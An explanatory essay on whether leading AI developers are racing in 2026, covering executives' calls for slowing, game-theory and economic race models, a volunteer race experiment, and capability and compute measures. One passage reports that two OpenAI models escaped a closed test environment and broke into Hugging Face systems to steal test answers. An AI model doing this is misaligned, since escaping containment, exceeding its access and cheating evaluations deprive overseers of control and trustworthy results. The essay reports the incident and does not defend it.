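# Attributing responsibility for racing among AI developers

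## Racing, ordinary progress and the question of blame

In 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies, who decide how fast their own companies go, said publicly that AI development should go more slowly. They say they do not simply slow down because a company that slows alone loses ground to rivals that do not. An observer has to work out whether competition really sets the pace, and then who, if anyone, is to blame for the result.

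The argument appears most plainly in "Pacing the Frontier", a short statement that employees of the main American AI companies published on 28 July. It asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing the whole field, in case that becomes necessary, but did not ask any company to slow down yet. The signers wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow by itself. The statement had 1,224 signatures a day later, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* by Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). Only about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff signed, according to a tally that Mowshowitz reprinted, but the signers were unusually senior. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists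 of OpenAI and Meta, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies (Nolan, 2026).

The September calls went further. On the 12th, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities now, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he agreed, and that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI makes the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right". Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the details needed work but that the "direction is correct". Hassabis no longer ran the company by then, as Nolan (2026) had covered his departure as chief executive in August, in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*.

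Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, pushed back against a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), although the company's chief scientist had signed in July. AsiaOne's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a lawsuit of 18 September alleging that the apparent consensus violates antitrust law.

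### What frontier developers do

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Meta, SpaceXAI and several Chinese companies compete with them. Some of the Chinese companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can run the models.

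Work on a model begins with chips, data and a design. In the first stage, pretraining, the model is trained on vast quantities of data, mostly to predict what comes next in a text. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and gives it practice at tasks such as programming. The developer then tests the model, partly for dangerous abilities, adds safeguards and releases it, often to a few customers before everyone else. A company in a hurry can save time at any of these steps. Some ways of doing so, such as using a better training method, don't make the model less safe, but others, such as dropping half the tests, can.

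Outsiders mostly see releases, and by then a developer may have used a model internally for months, so a count of product launches can miss where a company is moving fastest. In July OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them an unreleased research system, had broken out of a closed test environment. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, to steal the answers to the security test they were taking. Nolan linked the timing of the employees' statement to this breach.

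AI developers hurry partly because customers and investors tend to favour whoever has the best model. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that in September both Anthropic and OpenAI had been preparing to sell shares to the public, though OpenAI had postponed its sale. A less ordinary reason is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. If better models speed up the building of the next ones, a small lead could grow into a large one. Anthropic disclosed in June that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the company's internal code. Governments give developers another reason to hurry. Asked in September whether the industry should slow down, Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins".

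The value of being first is uncertain, partly because a leader's advances can spread to competitors. Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, lets a follower catch up for much less than the leader spent. Willison noted that Amodei wanted a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation. A developer's belief that the first to arrive will win everything can still drive its behaviour, even if the belief is false.

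### Racing and ordinary progress

A developer is racing when it goes faster or takes less care than it otherwise would because of what its rivals do or what it expects them to do. Ordinary progress would have happened at the same speed and with the same care whatever rivals did. The two can look identical from outside because they differ in their cause.

Suppose that one company releases a better model every two months, helped by cheaper chips and good researchers. It is not racing, because it would keep the same schedule and the same safety tests if every rival closed tomorrow. Another company releases only one model a year, but it is racing, because it cut the safety tests for its latest model from a planned ten weeks to four when it heard that a competitor was about to launch.

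Altman's account of pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities improve without halting development, has the same structure. In a post that ABC News quoted, he wrote that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be". A developer that does this may still move faster in 2027 than it did in 2025. Nobody can tell from its speed alone whether it is pacing, because that depends on how fast it could have gone.

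Racing is also narrower than reaction, which is any change in one developer's conduct caused by a rival's conduct. A reaction can make a developer more careful. Amodei's September plan included a commitment to give outside evaluators employee-like access to Anthropic. Altman called this a "great idea" and said that OpenAI would do the same. If OpenAI would not have done so without Anthropic's example, that is a reaction, and the opposite of racing. Amodei calls the pattern he hopes for a "race to the top", which can be confusing because it is not racing in the sense used here.

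### A race that nobody chose

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has a standard model for the position the developers describe, called the prisoner's dilemma. Axios applied the name to them in July, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a version with two developers, A and B, each must either hold back or press on without knowing what the other will do. The numbers below are invented, and a higher number means a better outcome for that developer, all things considered.

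| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A presses on** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by also holding back and 4 by pressing on and taking B's customers. If B presses on, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by pressing on. So A does better by pressing on whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore press on and get 2 each, though they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Neither wanted this outcome or agreed to it, and neither behaved worse than the other.

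Exchanging promises would not stop A and B from racing, since each gains by breaking its word, but a penalty would. A penalty of more than 1 point for pressing on lowers the 4 below 3 and the 2 below 1, so holding back becomes the better choice whatever the other developer does. The experts whose view Nolan reported reason in roughly the same way. They think no company can credibly slow down by itself, so the companies look to government for rules that bind all of them at once.

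The table gives pressing on alone the highest payoff, 4, but that number is doubtful because a company that loses control of its own system suffers along with everyone else. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Someone who believes that might value pressing on alone at, say, 2.5 instead of 4. A would then prefer to hold back if B does, and would press on only for fear that B will. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or stag hunt.

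Let *p* be the probability, in A's eyes, that B holds back. The expected value to A is 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) if it holds back and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) if it presses on, so holding back is better for A when *p* is greater than two thirds. Below that, A presses on, B sees this and does the same, and A takes B's response as proof that it was right to be suspicious. In this case a race can start from a mistaken guess, and a reliable way for A and B to check on each other might be enough to stop it without any penalty.

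The common remark "we would slow down if the others did" is true of a developer in the assurance game but false in a strict prisoner's dilemma, where a developer that saw the others slow down would press on and take the 4. The most that developer could honestly say is that it would accept a rule binding everyone. Some developers may prefer that everyone press on rather than hold back, perhaps because they expect to win or want the benefits of AI sooner. They face no dilemma, though they can still cite competition as an excuse. Any of these developers could have endorsed the July statement, so an endorsement does little to show which kind a developer is.

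In the strict dilemma, A presses on even if it is certain that B will hold back. A's speed therefore does not depend on B's, and anyone who looks for races by checking whether developers react to each other will miss this one. A is still racing, because without a competitor it would have no customers to take and no payoff of 4 to gain. To decide whether a developer is racing, one has to compare its behavior with what it would do if it had no competition. Observing it while a rival temporarily slows down does not provide that comparison.

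Real developers, unlike A and B, also choose again every few months. Repetition can sustain restraint because each side can punish a breach in the next round, provided that it notices the breach and still cares about the next round. AI developers can't count on either condition. Training happens in private, and a developer that expects recursive self-improvement may think that one round will settle everything. There are also more than two players, and the same table can be applied to states. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, for example, rejected a pause on the ground that "the Chinese won't pause".

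Still, OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after the Hugging Face breach without waiting for anyone else, so "no company can slow alone" is too strong as it stands. A pause after a security failure is a special case and gives little evidence of what a company would give up over a year. But it does suggest that the 1 that the table assigns to holding back alone depends on how long the company holds back.

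### Four questions

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had trained models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned that September with a widely quoted post. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote, and both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence. He may be right, but his post conflates a claim about causes with a judgment about conduct, as does much of the public argument. That argument involves four questions: whether there is a race, who is reacting to whom, who broke a promise, and who is to blame.

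Whether there is a race depends on how fast and how carefully developers would have worked without competition. The evidence has to include some estimate of that, based for example on a long-run trend in capabilities or a record of how much time developers used to spend on tests. Participants' statements are also some evidence. In June Hassabis, then still running Google DeepMind, spoke of "the most ferocious competitive environment" in history at an event reported by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026). He was well placed to know, but blaming competition can also excuse a developer's conduct, so an executive has reason to do it whether or not the claim is true.

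To find out who is reacting to whom, an observer needs to know what each developer did, when it did it, and when it learned of the rival's move. The observer also has to rule out shared causes. If a new generation of chips reaches every company in the same quarter, they may all speed up without reacting to one another. Companies seldom announce that they have cut a test short because of a competitor. OpenAI's adoption of outside evaluators is unusually easy to trace because Altman said publicly whose idea he was taking up.

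A broken promise is easier to establish, at least when the promise is clear, because it requires only the text and a record of what the company did, not an estimate of what would have happened without rivals. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face breach might have reached the "critical" level in OpenAI's safety policy, at which the company had pledged to pause development. OpenAI had not confirmed this. Whether it owed a pause, and whether the pause it made was the one it owed, depend on OpenAI's policy and conduct, not on Anthropic's speed. Racing and breaking a promise can therefore each occur without the other, as when companies race without having promised anything definite.

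Blame depends on all of this and also on a moral standard. The relevant facts include what a developer could foresee, what it would have lost by holding back, whether its restraint would have changed anything, and how it responded to proposed rules. A company stuck in a prisoner's dilemma has strong reason to welcome a law that also binds its rivals, so lobbying against such a law would count heavily against the excuse that competition forced it to race. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made this kind of accusation in September. Axios reported that he pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. OpenAI said that it was pushing for mandatory national safety requirements and supporting state legislation. Both accounts can be accurate. A company may oppose an audit bill for reasons unrelated to speed, so judging the charge would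 require reading the bills as well as the lobbying record.

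## What racing looks like in models and experiments

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer can only hold back or press on, so it can't show how much care a developer would give up in a race, or how that amount changes when a rival catches up. Other models can, and two researchers have tested a simple race with paid volunteers. The models and the experiment suggest what an observer should see if developers are racing, although the models differ on some points, such as whether it helps for rivals to know more about each other.

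### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the standard starting point. In its model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect the danger, because their systems never come into use.

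A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the other teams. At an enmity of 0, it doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and μ. When μ is large, capability mostly decides the race, but when μ is small, a team can win by cutting corners.

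Suppose no team knows any team's capability, even its own. If one of *n* teams lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* to the team and losing to an equally careful rival is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so the difference is *se* and the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case its risk of disaster is now ε higher, an expected loss of ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If μ/(*en*) is above 1, the teams choose complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

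If each team instead knows its own capability but not the others', weak teams take the most risk, because a team of capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team. With an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety level to just under 0.3, and winning would then be worth just under 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, so the second team doesn't try to overtake. A leader with a smaller lead must cut precautions further to stay in front.

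The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster when μ is 2:

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, enmity 1** | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| **5 teams, enmity 1** | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| **2 teams, enmity 0.5** | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| **5 teams, enmity 0.5** | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk here, as one would expect, and more information also raises it, which is less obvious. But adding teams can sometimes lower the risk. Going from two teams to five cuts it from about 2% to 0.5% when μ is 6, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability. This happens because only weak teams take risks in that case, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

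The percentages depend on simple assumptions and aren't forecasts for real companies. Each team also chooses its precautions only once, so it can't respond to a rival's cuts. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that real teams might reach the equilibrium through small cuts made in response to one another, but the model leaves out that process, so its teams can race hard without changing their behavior over time.

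### Races without a safety cost

Rivalry does not necessarily make anything more dangerous. In classic economic models of patent races, firms go faster by spending more money. *Market Structure And Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms competing for a single prize, where a larger investment gives a firm a better chance of making the discovery in any given year. Once at least two firms are competing, adding another makes each invest less, but the discovery still comes sooner on average because more firms are looking for it. With invented numbers, two firms that each make discoveries at a rate of 0.10 a year would take five years on average, and three firms at 0.08 each would take a little over four.

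In Loury's model, firms waste money by duplicating each other's work, but discovering something early carries no safety risk. So if AI progress speeds up as new companies enter the field, that doesn't show that any one company is hurrying more or taking less care.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, adds a shared risk of catastrophe and gets a different result for individual firms. Each lab gains from arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger its speed creates, and each races harder when there are more labs. In an illustrative calculation, three racing labs pass through a period of AI takeoff in 18 months, compared with 69 months under a common rule on how much they put into research. The exact months depend on the calibration, but in real cases too, a new competitor can make existing ones either slow down or speed up, depending on who bears the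 risks of speed.

Rivalry also affects timing. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) models firms deciding when to adopt a new technology. With two firms, each is tempted to adopt just before the other, and this threat pushes adoption earlier until going first is worth no more than going second. But if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait and adopt late. An AI developer that launches a few weeks early to beat a rival may be responding to the same threat of preemption. Whether the earlier launch is dangerous depends on what the developer would have done with those weeks.

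The gap between competitors also affects how hard they race. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, describe races in which firms compete hard while they are nearly level, and the others drop out once one pulls far enough ahead. A follower stays in only if it has some chance of becoming the favorite. Without that chance, it may quit at the start even if the leader is only slightly ahead. A follower can have a chance if the work has several stages, since it might finish an early one first, or if the leader learns of its progress only after a delay. AI development seems to have both features. A lab can find a better training method and keep it private for months, which gives even a company well behind the leader a reason to keep trying.

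### What rivals know and whether they believe it

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion from the claim that information makes a race more dangerous, because the firms in their model can respond to what they learn. That claim is awkward for anyone who wants AI companies to be more open. In the model, two firms keep improving a technology until they choose to stop for good, and each advance risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits. When the risk is small compared with the profit from improving, a firm continues whatever its rival does. When the risk is larger, the firms are in an assurance game, where each prefers to stop only if the other does.

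If each firm sees at once when the other stops, the race ends at a definite point. If they learn this too slowly, or trust each other too little, both may go on forever, and disaster becomes certain. The two results about information are compatible, because knowing that a rival is close behind can make a developer less careful, while knowing that the rival has stopped can let it stop too. Someone designing rules on openness would therefore want to know which of these facts the rules would reveal.

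At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. His answer fits the assurance game, but it is weak evidence, as is an endorsement of the July statement.

In a later model, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets firms pause and restart while safety research advances at a steady rate. In one equilibrium, the leader gets a certain distance ahead of safety research and then waits, while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. A follower may therefore be going at full speed even when pacing at the frontier is succeeding, so the leader's speed is better evidence of whether the industry is racing. At intermediate levels of risk, racing and pacing are both equilibria, so two industries with the same technology and profits could behave quite differently. Pacing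 is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal capabilities until they deploy them.

Warnings about danger are also a problem, because a competitor has a motive to exaggerate them. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, models two labs that each have a private system for detecting danger. Each lab decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. Both labs fear losing their positions, so they set too high a threshold of risk for taking action. Even a compelling warning then fails to make them act together, and the safety work comes too late or not at all. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the tendency of some systems to stay in an old state when conditions have changed.

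Sharing evidence of danger does not reliably stop labs from racing. A lab can choose to show only its most alarming results, and a rival that suspects this will discount them. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence. So if a developer ignores a competitor's warning, an observer should ask whether it had any way of checking, since it may have had honest doubts rather than been racing.

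Even a safety warning that everyone believes can lead a rival lab to speed up. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Altman called the presentation "fear-based marketing". *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) analyzes a warning of this kind, which proves that a danger exists but also suggests that the lab giving it is ahead. The rival weighs the danger against the value of catching up, and speeds up only some of the time. If it always did, so many advanced labs would keep quiet that a warning would no longer be much of a sign of progress, and trying to catch up would not be worthwhile. Some warnings should therefore produce no visible response even where the competitive pressure is real.

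Ding accepts that public records can't show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, is a clearer example of a developer reacting to a rival. OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere and went faster as a result, but there is no sign that it took less care.

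*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) suggests that a limited disaster might not slow a race in which the winner takes everything, though some people expect it to succeed where warnings fail. A small disaster may persuade every player that the danger is greater than they thought, but each still has nearly the same reason to finish first, and in some conditions the disaster speeds up the race. A disaster would help if it led governments to change the rewards, for example by making developers liable for harm.

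### A race with paid volunteers

All these models assume that the players calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, put them in pairs and told each to act for a company in a technological race. Their main analysis covers 338 participants.

In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved it 1.5. Each player earned 1 unit of the experiment's currency for the round if both chose Safe, and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied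 shared it.

Only a player who won or tied for first could suffer a setback, which wiped out all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe moves multiplied by their group's maximum risk, which was 10%, 60% or 90%. For example, a player in the 60% group who chose Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of a setback if they won or tied for first.

The researchers registered their main hypotheses before collecting data, so they could not choose hypotheses to fit the results. They expected people to play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected a player's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe moves. The data supported neither hypothesis. Players chose Unsafe about 56% of the time in both groups.

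The rules may explain part of this, because a little unsafe play was a good bet in every group. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in a nine-round game wins the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk is 90%, that move carries only a 10% risk of a setback, and it raises expected earnings from 59 to about 99.

The researchers added the 10% group later, and its players chose Unsafe more often, 64% of the time. But the groups also differed in nationality. About 69% of the players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. Once the analysis controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the risk groups were no longer statistically significant.

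In an exploratory analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, players were more likely to choose Unsafe when their opponent had done so in the previous round. The coefficient was 0.61 or 0.64, depending on whether the analysis included the player's first move, which means the odds of an Unsafe move were about 1.8 to 1.9 times as high. That would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to roughly 65%.

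This result is only suggestive, because two people who both like taking risks will seem to copy each other even if neither is paying attention to the other. When a separate analysis in the paper gave each pair its own general level of Unsafe play, the coefficient fell to 0.28, just short of the usual standard of significance (*p* = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading these associations as the causal effect of one move on the next.

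The evidence on falling behind is also weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each additional step behind was associated with about a third higher odds of an Unsafe move, but this result was barely significant and lost significance when the analysis left out first moves. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates point slightly the other way, with players more likely to choose Unsafe again if they were ahead.

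Even a secure result would not carry over directly to companies. The volunteers played as anonymous individuals for a few pounds over about nine rounds, and saw every move their opponent made. A company has investors, regulators, a reputation and staff who may object or resign, and it often doesn't know what its rivals are doing. With more than two competitors, it isn't obvious whom to copy. The setback in the game harmed only the player who took the risk, while an AI disaster could harm everyone, so the experiment leaves out the shared danger that is central to most of the models.

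Every volunteer also had an opponent. Without a comparison group working alone, the experiment can't show how much of the Unsafe play was due to competition, which one would need to know to call it racing. It does show that people can respond to an opponent's last move in a simple race, and it suggests how large that response might be.

### What an observer should look for

One sign of racing is that a developer shortens its tests or brings forward a training run soon after learning what a competitor has done. A developer that doesn't show this pattern may still be racing, since the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* race without reacting to each other.

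In the models, developers who are behind take more risks, but only up to a point, since a company with no hope of catching up may give up. The pressure should be greatest on followers within reach of the lead and on a leader whose lead is shrinking. One way to check for this pressure is to see whether a leader's testing gets shorter as the gap closes. A poorly funded company may test less just because it has fewer staff, so it is better to compare its testing with its own past practice than with a richer rival's.

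The third signature of racing is that a developer slows down when its rivals are careful. A developer that cut its tests from ten weeks to four under pressure should go back towards ten when the rival delays its launch. This is harder to explain by a lasting shared cause such as cheaper chips, which would keep everyone moving fast, although a new law or a frightening accident could slow several companies at once. The developer also has to be able to see the rival's restraint. OpenAI's partial pause after the Hugging Face breach was a chance to look for this response, but a competitor that couldn't tell how much work had stopped, or for how long, would have had little reason to slow down.

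## Measuring the ordinary pace of AI progress

Distinguishing racing from ordinary progress requires a baseline, an estimate of how fast a developer would have gone regardless of what its rivals did. Nobody can observe the industry without competition, so the past trend usually serves as the baseline. But AI developers were already competing in 2023. If they were racing then, the past trend includes the effects of that race, and comparing current progress with it shows only whether they are racing harder now.

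### Capability indices

A capability index combines many test scores into one number, so people can compare models that never took the same tests. The research group Epoch AI publishes the best-known one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It draws on more than three dozen benchmarks, or standard tests, and includes only models with at least four scores.

The method comes from item response theory, which examiners use to compare people who answered different questions. The online guide *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it places models and benchmarks on the same scale. In a standard version of the theory, a model of capability *C* should score 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. If *D* is 140 and *a* is 0.1, a model at 140 should score 50%, one at 150 73%, and one at 160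 88%. A computer searches for the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best match all the known scores at once.

On the same benchmark, a model at 190 would score 99.3% and one at 200 would score 99.8%, a difference too small to measure reliably. An index therefore needs a supply of harder tests, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* warns that AI progress is outpacing the tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the AI evaluation group METR, also reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

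The size of a point is also arbitrary. A model at 149 isn't 17% more capable than one at 127. Changing the unit wouldn't change the ratio between two growth rates, but stretching the top of the scale relative to the bottom would, which could create or remove a trend break (a lasting change in slope).

High scores may also overstate how useful a model is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task a model can finish 80% of the time, as implied by benchmark results, with what OpenAI and Google found in their own work. The benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's.

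The highest ECI score rose from 122 for OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023 to 174 by late 2026, according to the website Globaia, and the record changed hands 12 times. Epoch AI found that this growth sped up by about 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's measure of how long a task models can finish sped up by 40% that October. Another Epoch AI analysis found that after September 2024 reasoning models raised the record by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. They learn this through reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards success at tasks.

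Whether a break in a trend appears real depends partly on which curves the analyst tries. In April 2026 Epoch AI fitted several curves, including a straight line, a line with one bend and an exponential curve, to each of four measures of capability. A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch accepted the bend only if it improved the fit enough to justify the extra complexity. Epoch found acceleration in three of the four measures.

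### Computing power and money

Computing power is easier to measure than capability. Epoch AI estimates it from chip sales, data centers and what is known about individual training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, which are AI chips designed by Google, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. The number of chips shipped rose by about 65%, to roughly 800,000, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful chips.

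A shipment of chips doesn't show how their owner uses them, since the same chips can train a model, run experiments or serve customers. A better model also doesn't necessarily need a larger training run. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 each took less than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train, and many took far less. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, noted that people often overestimate this figure.

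AI progress comes from better methods as well as more computing power. Researchers combine the two into what Epoch AI calls effective compute, which is the computing power used in training multiplied by the gain in efficiency. A company that uses three times as much computing power, with methods four times as efficient, has twelve times the effective compute.

Estimates of the efficiency gain vary widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* found that the least computing power any model needed to reach a given level of capability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year from 2023 to 2025. At those rates, a level that took 10²⁶ operations to reach would take between 2 × 10²⁴ and 6 × 10²⁴ a year later. This is the rate at which followers become able to repeat what others have done with less computing power, perhaps partly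 through distillation, so it can't simply be used as a measure of how fast the frontier advances.

Financial measures are another step removed from capability. Data center spending reflects what companies expect to need, often well before the chips are in use, and listed companies publish it in their accounts. Much of that spending is for services unrelated to frontier models. Revenue reflects what customers will pay for and helps fund the next round of chips. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the first part of 2026, it was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold.

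An industry's total revenue can accelerate like this even if no company's growth rate rises. Todd points out that OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and that Anthropic's share of the total was rising. Suppose OpenAI starts with 90% of revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, 5.1-fold in the second and 6.6-fold in the third.

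### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Its loss at that point is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual next token, and the published figure is an average over many tokens. Developers often convert this average into perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 8 means the model's predictions are as uncertain, on average, as a choice among 8 equally likely tokens. Lowering perplexity from 8 to 4 would cut the loss from 2.08 to 1.39.

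Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss has stayed useful as a measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete. Developers usually keep their loss figures secret, but on 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a curve running from GPT-3.5 to an unreleased model. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied on 4 December with his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Both were discussing whether loss could help to set common limits on AI development.

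Loss doesn't measure what a model learns in reinforcement learning, as Kaplan stresses. Lorica gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but a capability score of only 137, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Anyone who relied on loss would have missed much of the progress of 2024 and 2025.

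Loss also depends on the test text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so a company's trend is more informative than a comparison between two companies. Loss can't fall to zero, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Nobody knows the minimum, so a slower decline could mean that research has slowed or that loss is near its minimum.

### Has progress doubled in speed?

The most detailed study of one developer's pace is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or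 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The published part of the case is based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes some unreleased models. The method fits a line that bends at some date τ. The score rises by *b* points a year before τ and by *b* + *d* points a year afterwards, so the acceleration is (*b* + *d*)/*b*. METR's main estimate was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Since the newer trend is about 29 points a year, the older one must have been about 15. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

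*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, but thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR may still be right, and it may have had stronger evidence than it could publish. But small differences in wording can matter when the figures are secret. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 when METR did the calculation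 using the private version of the same report.

Part of the dispute is whether progress has sped up or only jumped once. A company that starts to build much larger models may make a single jump and then continue at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that Anthropic's public models alone could fit that pattern, with the jump at Claude Mythos, but argues that the unreleased models rule it out because they continue to improve at a faster pace after the jump. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits the data quite well. With so few models, part of the apparent change in slope could be a jump.

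In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024, the forum writer nostalgebraist raised a more basic objection to METR's explanation, arguing that the industry's trend break in 2024 was really a break at OpenAI. OpenAI's pace of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and its models then held the record for a while. Anthropic's trend didn't break until late 2025, when its pace also roughly doubled.

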